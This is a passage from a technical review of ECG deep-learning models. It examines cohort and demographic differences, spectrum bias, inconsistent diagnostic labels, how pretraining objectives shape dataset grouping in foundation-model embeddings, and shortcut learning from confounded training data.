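The embeddings of UK Biobank and MESA participants overlapped extensively, but those of CHS participants were mostly separate. Age did not explain this separation. Among people aged 70 to 75, CHS embeddings were 37.6 units from those of the other cohorts, whereas the embeddings of two UK Biobank groups ten years apart in age differed by only 9.9 units.

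The type of machine alone is an unlikely explanation, because MESA and CHS used the same model and MESA still overlapped with UK Biobank. However, the CHS files stored voltages in steps of 1 microvolt, compared with about 5 in the other two cohorts, and traces of this difference may have remained after the researchers converted all three to the same scale. They suggest that differences in recording practice between eras, the selection of participants and long-term trends in the population all contributed, but they could not separate these causes.

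The predictions were still useful despite the gap. For each standard deviation increase in the predicted smallest volume, adjusted for body size, the risk of developing atrial fibrillation rose by 37% in UK Biobank, 34% in MESA and 41% in CHS. But these figures compare participants within the same cohort, so, like an AUROC within one dataset, they would not reveal a shift that affected everyone in CHS.

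### Race, ethnicity and low ejection fraction

An early test of whether such differences reduce accuracy came from Noseworthy and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They studied a network that detects a left ventricular ejection fraction of 35% or less, meaning that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out too little of its blood. The network came from 44,959 patients, 96.2% of them non-Hispanic White. The researchers tested it on 52,870 others, using ultrasound as the reference:

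| Group | Patients tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 44,524 | 0.931 |
| Black or African American | 651 | 0.937 |
| Asian | 557 | 0.961 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 331 | 0.937 |
| American Indian or Native Alaskan | 223 | 0.938 |

A version of the heart-function model trained only on White patients also reached an AUROC of at least 0.930 in every group. A separate network could partly infer race from the ECG, with AUROCs of 0.84 for identifying Black patients and 0.76 for White patients, but the heart-function model's accuracy did not visibly depend on race. The smaller groups had only a few hundred patients each, and only some of them would have had a low ejection fraction, so the test could have missed moderate differences in accuracy.

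Later work on the same task agrees with this result. Hsieh and colleagues trained models on White patients only, on non-White patients only, or on a mixture, using the same number of ECGs each time. The AUROC for Black patients was 0.925, 0.908 and 0.916 respectively. Training on men only gave an AUROC of 0.882 for women, slightly higher than the 0.864 from training on women only. However, the encoder had already been pretrained on 983,200 ECGs from several countries, so the "White-only" model had not learned from White patients alone.

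Despite equal AUROCs, 55% of the Black patients flagged by the White-only model had a low ejection fraction, compared with 38% of the flagged White patients, because the condition was more common among the Black patients (about 17% against 11%, judging from the published sensitivity and specificity). Performance can also differ between clinics more than the AUROC suggests. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* combined five external validations of such models. Excluding one with only six cases, specificity ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

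Results for predicting future heart failure are less consistent. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* reports that a model developed on White and Black Americans was equally accurate in MESA, which also includes Chinese American and Hispanic participants. But the review *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* cites a study in which accuracy was markedly lower for young Black women, and Cardiovascular Business' *AI models for predicting heart failure still far from perfect* describes Stanford research in which models did much worse in older patients. The reassuring findings on low ejection fraction may therefore not hold for other tasks.

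### Spectrum bias

Studies often compare clearly sick patients with clearly healthy ones, which overestimates a test's accuracy in clinics that also see mild and doubtful cases. This error is called spectrum bias. *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence* (Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) measured it at the Mayo Clinic with models that detect severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart.

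The researchers had ECGs and ultrasound results for 258,607 patients, about 2.6% of whom had severe stenosis. They trained one model to distinguish severe stenosis from everything else, including mild and moderate stenosis. For the other, they left out patients with mild or moderate stenosis or certain other valve problems, so the model only had to distinguish severe cases from patients with none of these conditions.

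| Training patients | Test patients | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range | Whole range | 0.87 | 80% | 81% |
| Extremes only | Extremes only | 0.91 | 84% | 84% |
| Extremes only | Whole range | 0.86 | 83% | 73% |

The whole-range model kept its AUROC of 0.87 when the researchers reduced its dataset to the size of the other model's, so the number of patients did not cause the difference. It also did no worse on the extreme cases than on its own test group. On the whole range of patients, the model trained on extreme cases scored 0.86, only slightly lower than the whole-range model. Most of its apparent advantage came from the easier test. Its threshold was a larger practical problem because the researchers had chosen it on extreme cases. In the whole range of patients, 27% of those without severe stenosis received a false alarm, compared with 19% for the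 whole-range model.

Patients with mild or moderate stenosis cannot account for all of these extra false alarms, because they made up only 9.5% of those without severe disease. Even if the model had flagged every one of them, the false-alarm rate would have risen from 16% to about 24%. Most of the rest must come from patients who had other valve problems but no stenosis. The researchers had excluded these patients from the extreme group. A realistic test therefore needs patients with similar diseases as well as patients with milder forms of the same disease.

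Leaving out mild cases can also distort comparisons of embeddings. Mild cases tend to lie between healthy and severe ones, so diagnostic labels will be easier to separate in a dataset without them than in a complete one, even with the same encoder.

### One name for different conditions

Researchers who combine datasets usually match diagnoses by name. Reyna, Sadr and colleagues, in *Issues in the automated classification of multilead ECGs*, did this for an international competition in 2021. They translated the diagnoses into approximate codes from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, but did not correct for differences in labelling practice. Their counts show how large those differences are:

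| Dataset | Recordings | Atrial fibrillation | Atrial flutter | Complete right bundle branch block | Right bundle branch block, type not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, Germany | 21,837 | 1,514 | 73 | 542 | 0 |
| Georgia, United States | 10,344 | 570 | 186 | 28 | 542 |
| Chapman-Shaoxing, China | 10,247 | 1,780 | 445 | 0 | 454 |
| Ningbo, China | 34,905 | 0 | 7,615 | 1,096 | 195 |
| CPSC 2018, China | 6,877 | 1,221 | 0 | 0 | 1,857 |

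In atrial flutter the atria beat very fast but in an organised rhythm, unlike in atrial fibrillation. In the Ningbo data, 22% of recordings are labelled as flutter and none as fibrillation. This is hardly plausible as a description of the patients, so the flutter label probably covers both conditions. The competition counted the two kinds of right bundle branch block as one diagnosis, but counted flutter and fibrillation separately.

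Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 500 recordings with atrial fibrillation and 500 with normal rhythm, but B labels its fibrillation "flutter". A perfect encoder groups the recordings correctly, with all 1,000 fibrillation recordings in one cluster, but only half of these have the label "atrial fibrillation". Neighbour agreement on that label is therefore 0.5 in this cluster and 1 among the normal recordings, an average of 0.75. Corrected for chance, the score is 0.33, whereas it would be 1 if both hospitals used the same label. A classifier trained at A would correctly flag B's 500 fibrillation recordings, but all of them would count as false positives, so its measured specificity at B would be 50%.

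Broad categories cause a related problem. In the benchmark by Filice and colleagues, the category "conduction disturbance" is far broader in PTB-XL than in CODE-15%. In both the Georgia and Chinese data, it covers the same four conditions: first-degree atrioventricular block, complete and incomplete right bundle branch block, and left anterior fascicular block. With 2,500 to 4,999 recordings, ECGFounder's F1 score was 0.86 on PTB-XL, 0.88 on Georgia, 0.92 on the Chinese data and 0.95 on CODE-15%. Filice and colleagues suspect that PTB-XL is hard because its category is so broad.

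Even the two datasets with identical lists, Georgia and Ningbo, differ in which of the four conditions is most common. In Georgia it is first-degree block, with 769 recordings, and in Ningbo it is complete right bundle branch block, with 1,096. Complete right bundle branch block changes the shape of the QRS complex, while first-degree block may only lengthen the PR interval slightly. The stated total for the Chinese data in the benchmark matches Chapman-Shaoxing alone, but the data probably include Ningbo recordings too, because Reyna and colleagues list no Chapman-Shaoxing recordings under three of the four condition names.

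A shared vocabulary can reconcile the names of diagnoses across datasets, but not the criteria behind them. *Comparative Analysis of Data Augmentation for Clinical ECG Classification with STAR* (2025) converted one dataset's American Heart Association statements into SNOMED CT codes using a mapping reviewed by a cardiologist. Such a mapping can match "first-degree block" in two datasets, but cannot show whether both required a PR interval above 200 milliseconds.

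Diagnoses also differ in how much an ECG reveals about them. Abreu and colleagues distinguish measurements, such as a long PR interval, from diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from the ECG, such as atrial fibrillation, and from conditions that need other tests, such as a heart attack or inflammation around the heart. If some patients with one of these last conditions have the same trace as patients without it, an embedding of the ECG alone cannot fully separate the two groups. Abreu and colleagues therefore defined their 66 classes mainly by visible patterns and left the final diagnosis to the doctor.

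### Who or what assigned the label

Experts can label the same ECG differently even when they use the same criteria. Several cardiologists reviewed each of the 8,475 ECGs in the CODE-II test set. They agreed completely on 74.4%, and a majority vote decided the rest. The researchers had deliberately included rare diagnoses, so agreement on routine ECGs may be higher. In another Brazilian test set of 827 ECGs, the six people who labelled every recording ranged from cardiology experts to a medical student, according to *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning* (2025). Random disagreement blurs the boundary between diagnoses and lowers neighbour agreement in every dataset.

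Machine-generated statements are more consistent, but their errors can be systematic. Manufacturers' programs measure QRS duration slightly differently, so borderline recordings with nearly identical embeddings can get different labels. A dataset may also mix machine and expert labels, as the competition data do.

Billing codes describe the patient's medical history, which may not match the trace. Suppose 100 patients at hospital A have a code for atrial fibrillation, but 30 of them have a normal rhythm on the day of the recording. An encoder that represents the signal correctly will place those 30 among the normal recordings. At hospital B, cardiologists label each trace, so every patient with the label shows the disorder. A probe trained at B that classifies every trace correctly would have a measured sensitivity of 70% at A.

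CODE-II relies on patients' own reports for past diseases, including heart attacks (1.8% of patients) and Chagas disease (1.1%), a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. These reports miss undiagnosed illnesses. A patient who does not know about an infection counts as healthy, but the infection may already affect the ECG, so the ECG's embedding can lie among those of patients who reported the disease.

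Brody and colleagues' three cohorts used different combinations of these sources to identify new cases of atrial fibrillation. UK Biobank used self-reports, nurse interviews, hospital codes and death records. MESA used hospital codes and, for some participants, insurance claims. CHS used hospital codes, insurance claims and ECGs from clinic visits, which can reveal the disorder in people without symptoms. These differences could explain part of the gap between the 34% increase in risk in MESA and the 41% increase in CHS.

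## Effects of pretraining: what comparisons of ECG foundation models found

Pretraining can affect how strongly an embedding reflects differences in equipment and patients between datasets. It can weaken, strengthen or not change the influence of a hospital's machines on the embedding, depending partly on the pretraining task.

### What each pretraining objective rewards

In supervised multi-label pretraining, the network outputs a probability *p* for each possible diagnosis, and a recording can have several diagnoses. Training minimises a loss, which for each diagnosis is −log *p* if the recording has that label and −log(1 − *p*) if it does not. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2026) reports that ECGFounder was trained this way on 10.7 million recordings. Information about which machine made a recording lowers this loss only if some diagnoses are more common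 on one machine than on another, as with normal ECGs on the two PTB-XL devices. Otherwise the loss neither rewards nor penalises this information, so it can remain in the model's representations.

In contrastive pretraining, the network learns which recordings in a batch belong together. Khattak and colleagues took two recordings from each patient as a related pair and treated everyone else's recordings in the batch as unrelated. For recording *i* and its partner *j*, the loss is

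ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity between two embeddings (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) and τ is a constant, here 0.1. Their batches held 1,024 recordings from 512 patients. If an encoder gave every recording the same embedding, the loss would be log 1,023, or 6.93. Now suppose that four hospitals contribute equally to the batch, and that the embedding identifies the hospital and nothing else, with the hospitals at right angles to each other. Only 255 recordings are then plausible partners, and the loss falls to log 255, or 5.54. The encoder has improved without learning anything about the heart. If all 1,024 recordings came from one hospital, the same embeddings would give no improvement.

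In *TransECG-SSL*, Ayyub, Haider and colleagues (2026) use masked prediction with a loss equal to the average squared difference between the predicted and actual voltages in the hidden part of the signal. An accurate prediction has to reproduce the machine's amplification, filter distortion and leftover mains hum, so this loss encourages the model to retain information about them. HuBERT-ECG, a family of encoders in three sizes, instead predicts which category the hidden part belongs to, using categories from a clustering algorithm. If some of the clusters reflect equipment, the network needs information about equipment to predict them. The encoder ECG-FM combines masking with a contrastive task in which neighbouring segments count as related.

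Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict embeddings instead of voltages. One network, the student, processes the visible parts of the recording, and a small predictor uses its output to estimate what a second network, the teacher, outputs for the hidden parts. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, a common way to keep both networks from giving the same output for every input. Kim (2024), in *Learning General Representation of 12-Lead ECG with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, argues that this approach avoids having to predict unpredictable details such as noise. The argument does not extend to a dataset's trace, such as a filter or a hum frequency, which is the same throughout a recording and can be inferred from the visible parts. An encoder that output one fixed embedding per dataset would make the embedding of every hidden part perfectly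 predictable, while still giving different outputs for different datasets.

Two different encoders are named ECG-JEPA. Kim trained one on about 174,000 unfiltered recordings from the Chapman-Shaoxing, Ningbo and CODE-15% datasets. Kuba Weimann and Tim Conrad trained the other on about a million recordings from ten public datasets, according to *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning Framework for Multivariate Time Series* (2026). Filice and colleagues tested Weimann and Conrad's model, and Al-Masud and colleagues tested Kim's.

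### Six encoders on four datasets

Filice and colleagues compared ECGFounder, ECG-FM, the three sizes of HuBERT-ECG and ECG-JEPA on PTB-XL, CODE-15%, Georgia and the Chinese data. They froze each encoder and measured how well classifiers detected conduction disturbances and atrial fibrillation, using 15-fold cross-validation and samples of under 500 to over 5,000 recordings. They also scored how strongly the embeddings group by diagnosis and by dataset. In the following tables, higher scores for diagnosis and lower scores for dataset are better.

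Conduction disturbance, four datasets:

| Encoder | Neighbour agreement: diagnosis / dataset | Centroid separation: diagnosis / dataset | Adjusted Rand index: diagnosis / dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | 0.79 / 0.71 | 3.17 / 2.34 | 0.24 / 0.03 |
| ECG-FM | 0.75 / 0.80 | 2.43 / 2.78 | 0.23 / 0.31 |
| HuBERT-ECG small | 0.62 / 0.82 | 2.16 / 4.49 | 0.12 / 0.45 |
| HuBERT-ECG base | 0.57 / 0.81 | 1.62 / 4.38 | 0.02 / 0.47 |
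| HuBERT-ECG large | 0.58 / 0.82 | 1.45 / 4.36 | 0.03 / 0.42 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.66 / 1.00 | 2.30 / 7.19 | 0.07 / 0.98 |

Atrial fibrillation, three datasets (without PTB-XL):

| Encoder | Neighbour agreement: diagnosis / dataset | Centroid separation: diagnosis / dataset | Adjusted Rand index: diagnosis / dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | 0.88 / 0.72 | 6.23 / 2.76 | 0.70 / 0.12 |
| ECG-FM | 0.86 / 0.76 | 4.50 / 2.82 | 0.64 / 0.20 |
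| HuBERT-ECG small | 0.65 / 0.91 | 1.97 / 6.90 | 0.00 / 0.71 |
| HuBERT-ECG base | 0.63 / 0.90 | 1.84 / 5.33 | 0.04 / 0.69 |
| HuBERT-ECG large | 0.65 / 0.90 | 1.85 / 6.94 | 0.01 / 0.66 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.57 / 1.00 | 1.30 / 8.45 | 0.00 / 1.00 |

Filice and colleagues conclude that ECGFounder and ECG-FM organise their embeddings mainly by diagnosis, and HuBERT-ECG and ECG-JEPA mainly by dataset. The raw neighbour agreements favour the diagnosis, however, because their chance level is higher for two diagnoses than for three or four datasets. If the scores use the same balanced sample as the maps, the corrected values are:

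| Encoder | Conduction disturbance: diagnosis / dataset | Atrial fibrillation: diagnosis / dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.58 |
| ECG-FM | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.64 |
| HuBERT-ECG small | 0.24 / 0.76 | 0.30 / 0.87 |
| HuBERT-ECG base | 0.14 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.85 |
| HuBERT-ECG large | 0.16 / 0.76 | 0.30 / 0.85 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.32 / 1.00 | 0.14 / 1.00 |

For atrial fibrillation, the encoders still divide into the same two groups. For conduction disturbances, no encoder groups recordings more strongly by diagnosis than by dataset, although ECGFounder comes close and its other two scores still show stronger grouping by diagnosis. All three of ECG-FM's scores show stronger grouping by dataset, even before the correction.

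Filice and colleagues also report that the dataset comes to dominate HuBERT-ECG's representations as the model grows, but their scores show little sign of this. The dataset scores barely change with model size, and only the separation of conduction disturbances clearly weakens, mostly between the small and base versions.

The classification results broadly follow the diagnosis scores. With 500 to 2,499 recordings, ECGFounder's F1 for atrial fibrillation was 0.97 on CODE-15%, 0.93 on the Chinese data and 0.89 on Georgia, while ECG-JEPA's was 0.74, 0.73 and 0.63. Because the classes were balanced, a classifier that flagged every recording would have an F1 of 0.67. ECG-JEPA's embeddings were therefore of little use for detecting atrial fibrillation in the Georgia data.

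The link between dataset grouping and poor classification is weaker. With over 5,000 PTB-XL recordings, ECG-JEPA's F1 for conduction disturbances was 0.80, slightly above the 0.77 to 0.79 of the HuBERT-ECG models, even though it separated the datasets far more completely. All of these F1 scores come from training and testing within one dataset, so they cannot show whether an encoder that separates datasets produces classifiers that fail on a new one.

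### Other explanations for the ranking

The encoders differ in much more than their pretraining objective. The table combines the details given by Al-Masud and colleagues with those for Weimann and Conrad's model:

| Encoder | Network | Pretraining recordings | Test datasets used in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | Convolutional | 10.7 million | None listed |
| ECG-FM | Transformer | 1.5 million | PTB-XL, Georgia and the Chinese data |
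| HuBERT-ECG | Transformer | 9.1 million | All four |
| ECG-JEPA | Transformer | About 1 million | Ten public datasets, not listed by name |

ECGFounder, the encoder with no listed overlap, has the lowest dataset agreement. HuBERT-ECG, which was pretrained on all four datasets, has higher dataset agreement than ECG-FM, which was pretrained on three. The overlap could affect the scores because an encoder pretrained on several datasets together may have learned to tell them apart, and an encoder pretrained on a dataset may represent its diagnoses better.

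Ayyub and colleagues used three collections of single heartbeats to measure whether it helps to pretrain on the same collection used for testing. They pretrained an encoder on one collection without labels, froze it, and trained a linear probe on the test collection. For SVDB, a collection of recordings with abnormal beats from above the ventricles, balanced accuracy was 0.65 when pretraining used other patients from SVDB, and 0.56 or 0.59 when it used another collection. For the other two collections, the advantage was only 0.02 to 0.03. Pretraining on the test collection can therefore help even if no patient appears in both pretraining and testing.

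Preprocessing may also be a cause, because each encoder had its own procedure, so every score depends on both the encoder and its preprocessing. For example, Weimann and Conrad's model works at 500 samples per second, so its input can include the gap above 200 Hz that marks recordings made at 400 Hz. The input to an encoder that works at a lower rate doesn't include this gap.

*FOUND-AF* avoids both problems for atrial fibrillation. It tested nine encoders from five families on four collections of recordings, using the same filters and classifier for all of them. None of the collections appears in the pretraining data that Al-Masud and colleagues list for the families covered by both studies. ECGFounder was the strongest overall on every collection, so its lead in detecting atrial fibrillation probably does not depend on overlap or on its own preprocessing. However, *FOUND-AF* used a single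 lead and left out ECG-FM, and the ECG-JEPA it tested was Kim's.

Selecting the 50 most influential numbers in each embedding favours the diagnosis, and it may also have inflated the dataset scores. Filice and colleagues' published algorithm selects these 50 separately for each dataset. If the researchers then stacked the four tables without matching the columns, the same column would hold different features for different datasets, and the datasets would separate for that reason alone. ECGFounder's results suggest that this was not the main cause of the separation. Only 36% of its top features for atrial fibrillation were the same across datasets, yet its dataset agreement was the lowest of the six.

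The pooling that Filice and colleagues used to reduce each encoder's output to one row of numbers may explain more. Al-Masud and colleagues compared a linear classifier with one that learns how much weight to give each token. Their own encoder, ECG-CPC, consistently did worse with the linear classifier. They suggest that supervised and whole-recording contrastive objectives produce embeddings that remain useful after pooling, whereas objectives that work only on tokens do not. This matches the benchmark by Filice and colleagues, where the supervised encoder and the partly contrastive one ranked above HuBERT-ECG and ECG-JEPA, which both predict tokens. Some of ECG-JEPA's poor diagnosis scores may therefore reflect the pooling method rather than missing information.

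Three of the benchmark's six encoders are different sizes of one model, so it effectively compares four models that differ in objective, network, data and preprocessing at once. The difference between ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA is large enough to take seriously, but this comparison cannot establish that the objective caused it.

### Objectives compared on the same network

In *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models*, Al-Masud and Strodthoff (2026) compared five pretraining objectives that need no labels, using the same encoder and data for each. They pretrained on up to 11 million recordings and tested the models on 26 clinical tasks. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) performed best overall, slightly ahead of JEPA. Data2vec, which predicts a teacher's averaged internal outputs, performed worst. JEPA's second place is further evidence that predicting embeddings does not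 by itself produce the poor results that Filice and colleagues found for ECG-JEPA.

In CPC, the network predicts the embedding of an upcoming stretch of signal and has to pick it out from other stretches of the same recording. All of these stretches share the same hospital, machine and filters, so features that identify the dataset do not help the network choose. In theory, CPC should therefore give the network less incentive to encode those features than contrasting patients from different hospitals does. Al-Masud and Strodthoff did not test this, because they measured performance on each dataset and not how strongly the embeddings group by dataset.

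A structured state-space model, which carries a running summary of the signal forward in time, beat a transformer and a convolutional network on most tasks under all five objectives. The pretraining data mattered less than the choice of network, as performance was largely the same with about 750,000 recordings from either MIMIC-IV-ECG or HEEDB, the American hospital collection used to train ECGFounder.

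Ayyub and colleagues also used one network throughout, a transformer, but contrastive pretraining gave a balanced accuracy of only 0.20 to 0.35, below that of an untrained copy of the network on every collection. Masked prediction did far better, and adding a contrastive term to it brought only small, inconsistent gains. The contrastive task paired two noisy copies of one heartbeat and treated all other heartbeats in the batch as unrelated, including nearly identical normal beats, which may explain its poor results. Contrastive objectives can give very different results, and how they define a related pair matters at least as much as the fact that they are contrastive.

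### Pretraining cohorts and single-cohort batches

Khattak and colleagues tested directly whether pretraining can create dataset-level separability. Their CAPE (Contrasting by Augmented Patient Electrocardiograms) encoders all use the same convolutional architecture and the contrastive objective described above. The pretraining data were 5.2 million recordings from Boston, Vanderbilt, the Brazilian CODE network and a hospital in Shanghai. All signals had the same filtering, sampling rate and voltage units.

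Khattak and colleagues first pretrained one encoder on each of the four cohorts and one on all four combined. For each encoder, they trained small networks to predict age and sex on five labelled cohorts, and tested each network on the cohort it had trained on. The combined encoder did best, with an average age error of 7.9 years, against 8.2 for the Boston, Vanderbilt and Shanghai encoders and 8.4 for CODE. For sex, the AUROC was 0.955 for the combined encoder, 0.942 for Boston and Vanderbilt, 0.934 for CODE and 0.924 for Shanghai. The Boston encoder did well even though its cohort had the fewest patients. They attribute this to the wider variety of abnormal signals among hospital patients and the larger number of recordings per patient.

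The combined encoder's advantage disappeared when they trained the prediction networks only on Boston patients and tested them elsewhere. They compared it with a second encoder that had the same architecture and learned from the same four cohorts, but with every training batch drawn from a single cohort:

| Test cohort | Part of pretraining? | Age error in years: mixed / single-cohort batches | AUROC for sex: mixed / single-cohort batches |
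|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Yes | 7.9 / 7.8 | 0.939 / 0.937 |
| CODE, Brazil | Yes | 24.2 / 8.0 | 0.600 / 0.935 |
| Shanghai | Yes | 14.3 / 7.4 | 0.659 / 0.942 |
| UK Biobank | No | 5.8 / 5.9 | 0.974 / 0.977 |
| PTB-XL | No | 7.8 / 7.7 | 0.937 / 0.947 |

An error of 24 years is worse than always guessing Boston's average age of 64, which would be wrong by about 17 years in CODE if ages there follow a normal distribution. Clinical predictions were also worse with mixed batches. The AUROC for detecting a weakly pumping heart in Shanghai was 0.581 with mixed batches and 0.965 with single-cohort batches. For death within five years in CODE, it was 0.650 and 0.819, respectively.

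Mixed batches caused the large failures only in cohorts used in pretraining. This fits the worked example of the contrastive loss. Separating CODE and Shanghai from Boston lowered the loss, so the encoder could move them to regions of the embedding space where a network trained on Boston had no training data. UK Biobank and PTB-XL were never in the batches, so separating them from Boston would not have lowered the loss, and PTB-XL overlapped with Boston on the researchers' map. The results on CODE also varied widely across ten training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 30 years for the age error, as is typical when a network has to extrapolate.

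The distance between cohorts on t-SNE maps of the embeddings, measured as before, was 0.398 with mixed batches, 0.029 with single-cohort batches, and 0.089 for the encoder pretrained on Boston alone. ECGFounder was also pretrained on a single collection, so its relatively weak grouping by dataset may come from its data as much as from its supervised objective.

Fine-tuning the encoder on Boston labels did not reverse the harm from mixed-cohort batches. Single-cohort batches do not remove the incentive to separate groups within a cohort, such as recordings from CODE's two types of device, which still appear in the same batch.

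Khattak and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that pretraining can amplify differences between datasets and that this can harm a classifier. They studied one contrastive method and one architecture, and do not know whether masked or supervised pretraining has the same effect. They have not released the encoders, and most of the data are private, but a small public example with part of CODE and PTB-XL demonstrates the main result.

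### An untrained encoder as a baseline

Berger and colleagues measured how much pretraining adds in the first place. Their five pretrained encoders had all learned from MIMIC-IV-ECG, and their baseline was a ResNet18 with random weights. The table gives the average AUROC across each benchmark's labels, with linear probes trained on all the available labels:

| Task | Random encoder | Weakest pretrained encoder | Strongest pretrained encoder |
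|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythms, PTB-XL | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.968 |
| Rhythm and waveform labels, Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.947 |
| Broad diagnoses, PTB-XL | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.909 |
| Structural heart disease, EchoNext | 0.773 | 0.714 | 0.791 |
| Heart failure within a year | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

An encoder with random weights scored close to the best encoder on structural disease, which doctors confirm with ultrasound. When the probe had only 1% of the EchoNext labels, the random encoder scored highest, though three pretrained encoders were within the margin of error. Pretraining helped most with heart rhythms. With 1% of the PTB-XL rhythm labels, the random encoder was at chance (0.499), while the best pretrained encoder reached 0.834. The three strongest encoders overall were trained on doctors' text reports as well as ECG signals. The two trained on signals alone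 often scored lower than the random encoder.

Berger and colleagues suspect that the relevant signal is too clear for random convolutions to distort. The result depends on the network, since random transformers did worse than random ResNets in their tests. In the study by Ayyub and colleagues, masked pretraining also clearly improved the transformer's results on all three collections.

The same baseline would help interpret Filice and colleagues' dataset scores. Recordings cluster by source even without a learned encoder, so any network would probably show some dataset agreement. If a random encoder with ECG-JEPA's preprocessing also scored 1.00, the signals and the pipeline would explain the grouping, whereas a score of 0.6 would mean that pretraining had strengthened it. Their benchmark has no random encoder, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

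### Encoders with similar scores but different internal structure

Similar diagnostic scores do not mean that two encoders represent ECGs in the same way. Al-Masud and colleagues compared the layers of four encoders using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √(HSIC(*K*, *K*) · HSIC(*L*, *L*))

*K* is a table of the similarity between each pair of recordings in one layer's embeddings, and *L* is the same table for another layer. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how closely the two tables match. CKA is 1 if both layers arrange the recordings in the same way and near 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. It works for embeddings of different lengths because it compares the arrangements of recordings rather than individual numbers.

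One comparison used 2,500 PTB-XL recordings and the encoders as released. All the recordings came from one dataset, so it did not test dataset-level separability. Three of the encoders had almost the same AUROC after fine-tuning on PTB-XL (0.949 for ECG-CPC, 0.940 for Kim's ECG-JEPA and 0.934 for ECGFounder), but their internal structures as released were very different. In ECG-JEPA, ten consecutive layers were nearly identical and only the last one changed the arrangement much. In ECG-CPC, the later layers became progressively more distinct. ECGFounder's final embeddings had little in common with those of the other three encoders.

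ECG-JEPA and the fourth encoder, ST-MEM, had highly similar representations, although ECG-JEPA predicts embeddings and ST-MEM reconstructs voltages. Al-Masud and colleagues take the similarity of their early layers as a hint that architecture matters more than the objective, since both are transformers. But both models also learned from the same 174,000 recordings, so the shared data could explain the similarity.

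The later study by Al-Masud and Strodthoff, which used one network and one dataset, found that the pretraining objective also affects how distinct the layers are. CPC again produced the most distinct layers, while JEPA's were among the most redundant. They suggest that this may be why CPC did better on clinical tasks, but JEPA came a close second despite its redundant layers.

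## When diagnosis and dataset coincide in the training data

An embedding can separate datasets without harming a classifier. In the four-cloud example, the dataset axis did not help a classifier trained on one dataset, so the classifier did not use it. But if one dataset supplies most of the patients with a disease and another supplies most of the healthy ones, any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the diagnosis. A classifier can then learn to treat the 60 Hz mains hum of Brazilian recordings as a sign of disease. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the diagnosis in the training data only because of how researchers collected the data.

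Researchers often have little choice but to take cases and controls from different datasets, because confirmed cases of a rare or new disease tend to come from special studies and healthy controls from general databases. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examines chest X-ray models trained on positive and negative images from separate collections. It calls this near worst-case confounding and attributes most of the models' performance to shortcuts.

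### How a shortcut forms

If dataset A in the four-cloud example contributes only its recordings with atrial fibrillation, and dataset B only its normal ones, two clouds remain. One is centred at +3 on both axes and the other at −3 on both. The linear classifier with the fewest errors weights each axis in proportion to the distance between the clouds along it, so it gives the dataset axis as much weight as the diagnosis axis.

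Now replace atrial fibrillation with a condition that barely changes the ECG, so that sick and healthy patients are centred at +0.5 and −0.5 on the diagnosis axis. The dataset axis gets six times the weight of the diagnosis axis. On new recordings from A and B, the AUROC is practically 1. But suppose a third hospital, C, has both sick and healthy patients, and its recordings are centred at 0 on the dataset axis with the usual spread of 1. There the dataset axis adds only noise, and the AUROC is

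Φ(0.5 / (√2 · √(0.5² + 3²))) ≈ 0.55

A classifier that used only the diagnosis axis would reach 0.76. The next table compares these cases with ones in which the condition is equally common in A and B:

| Condition | Equally common in A and B: AUROC on A and B / on C | Only in A: AUROC on A and B / on C |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect (centres at ±3) | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Hard to detect (centres at ±0.5) | 0.76 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.55 |

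The shortcut does serious damage only in the bottom right cell, which also has the largest gap between results on familiar and unfamiliar sources.

### Why cross-validation does not reveal it

In ordinary cross-validation on the pooled recordings, each fold contains sick patients from A and healthy patients from B. The shortcut works as well in the test fold as in the training folds, so a model that relies on it scores higher than one that does not. Keeping each patient within one fold does not prevent this. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues point out in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024) that bias from data acquisition is spread equally over all the folds. Their COVID-19 network had an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out X-rays from its public training collection and 0.64 on X-rays from their own hospital network.

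An alternative is to leave out one whole source at a time. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* found that this method's estimates of performance on a new source had close to zero bias but varied more than those of ordinary cross-validation. The method works only if the sources contain both sick and healthy patients. If all the sick patients are in A and all the healthy ones are in B, a model trained without A has no sick patients to learn from.

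Even a separate test set can be misleading if its positive and negative examples come from different sources, as they did in the training data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection* warns that models may find the same shortcuts in such a test set.

### The 2025 competition on Chagas disease

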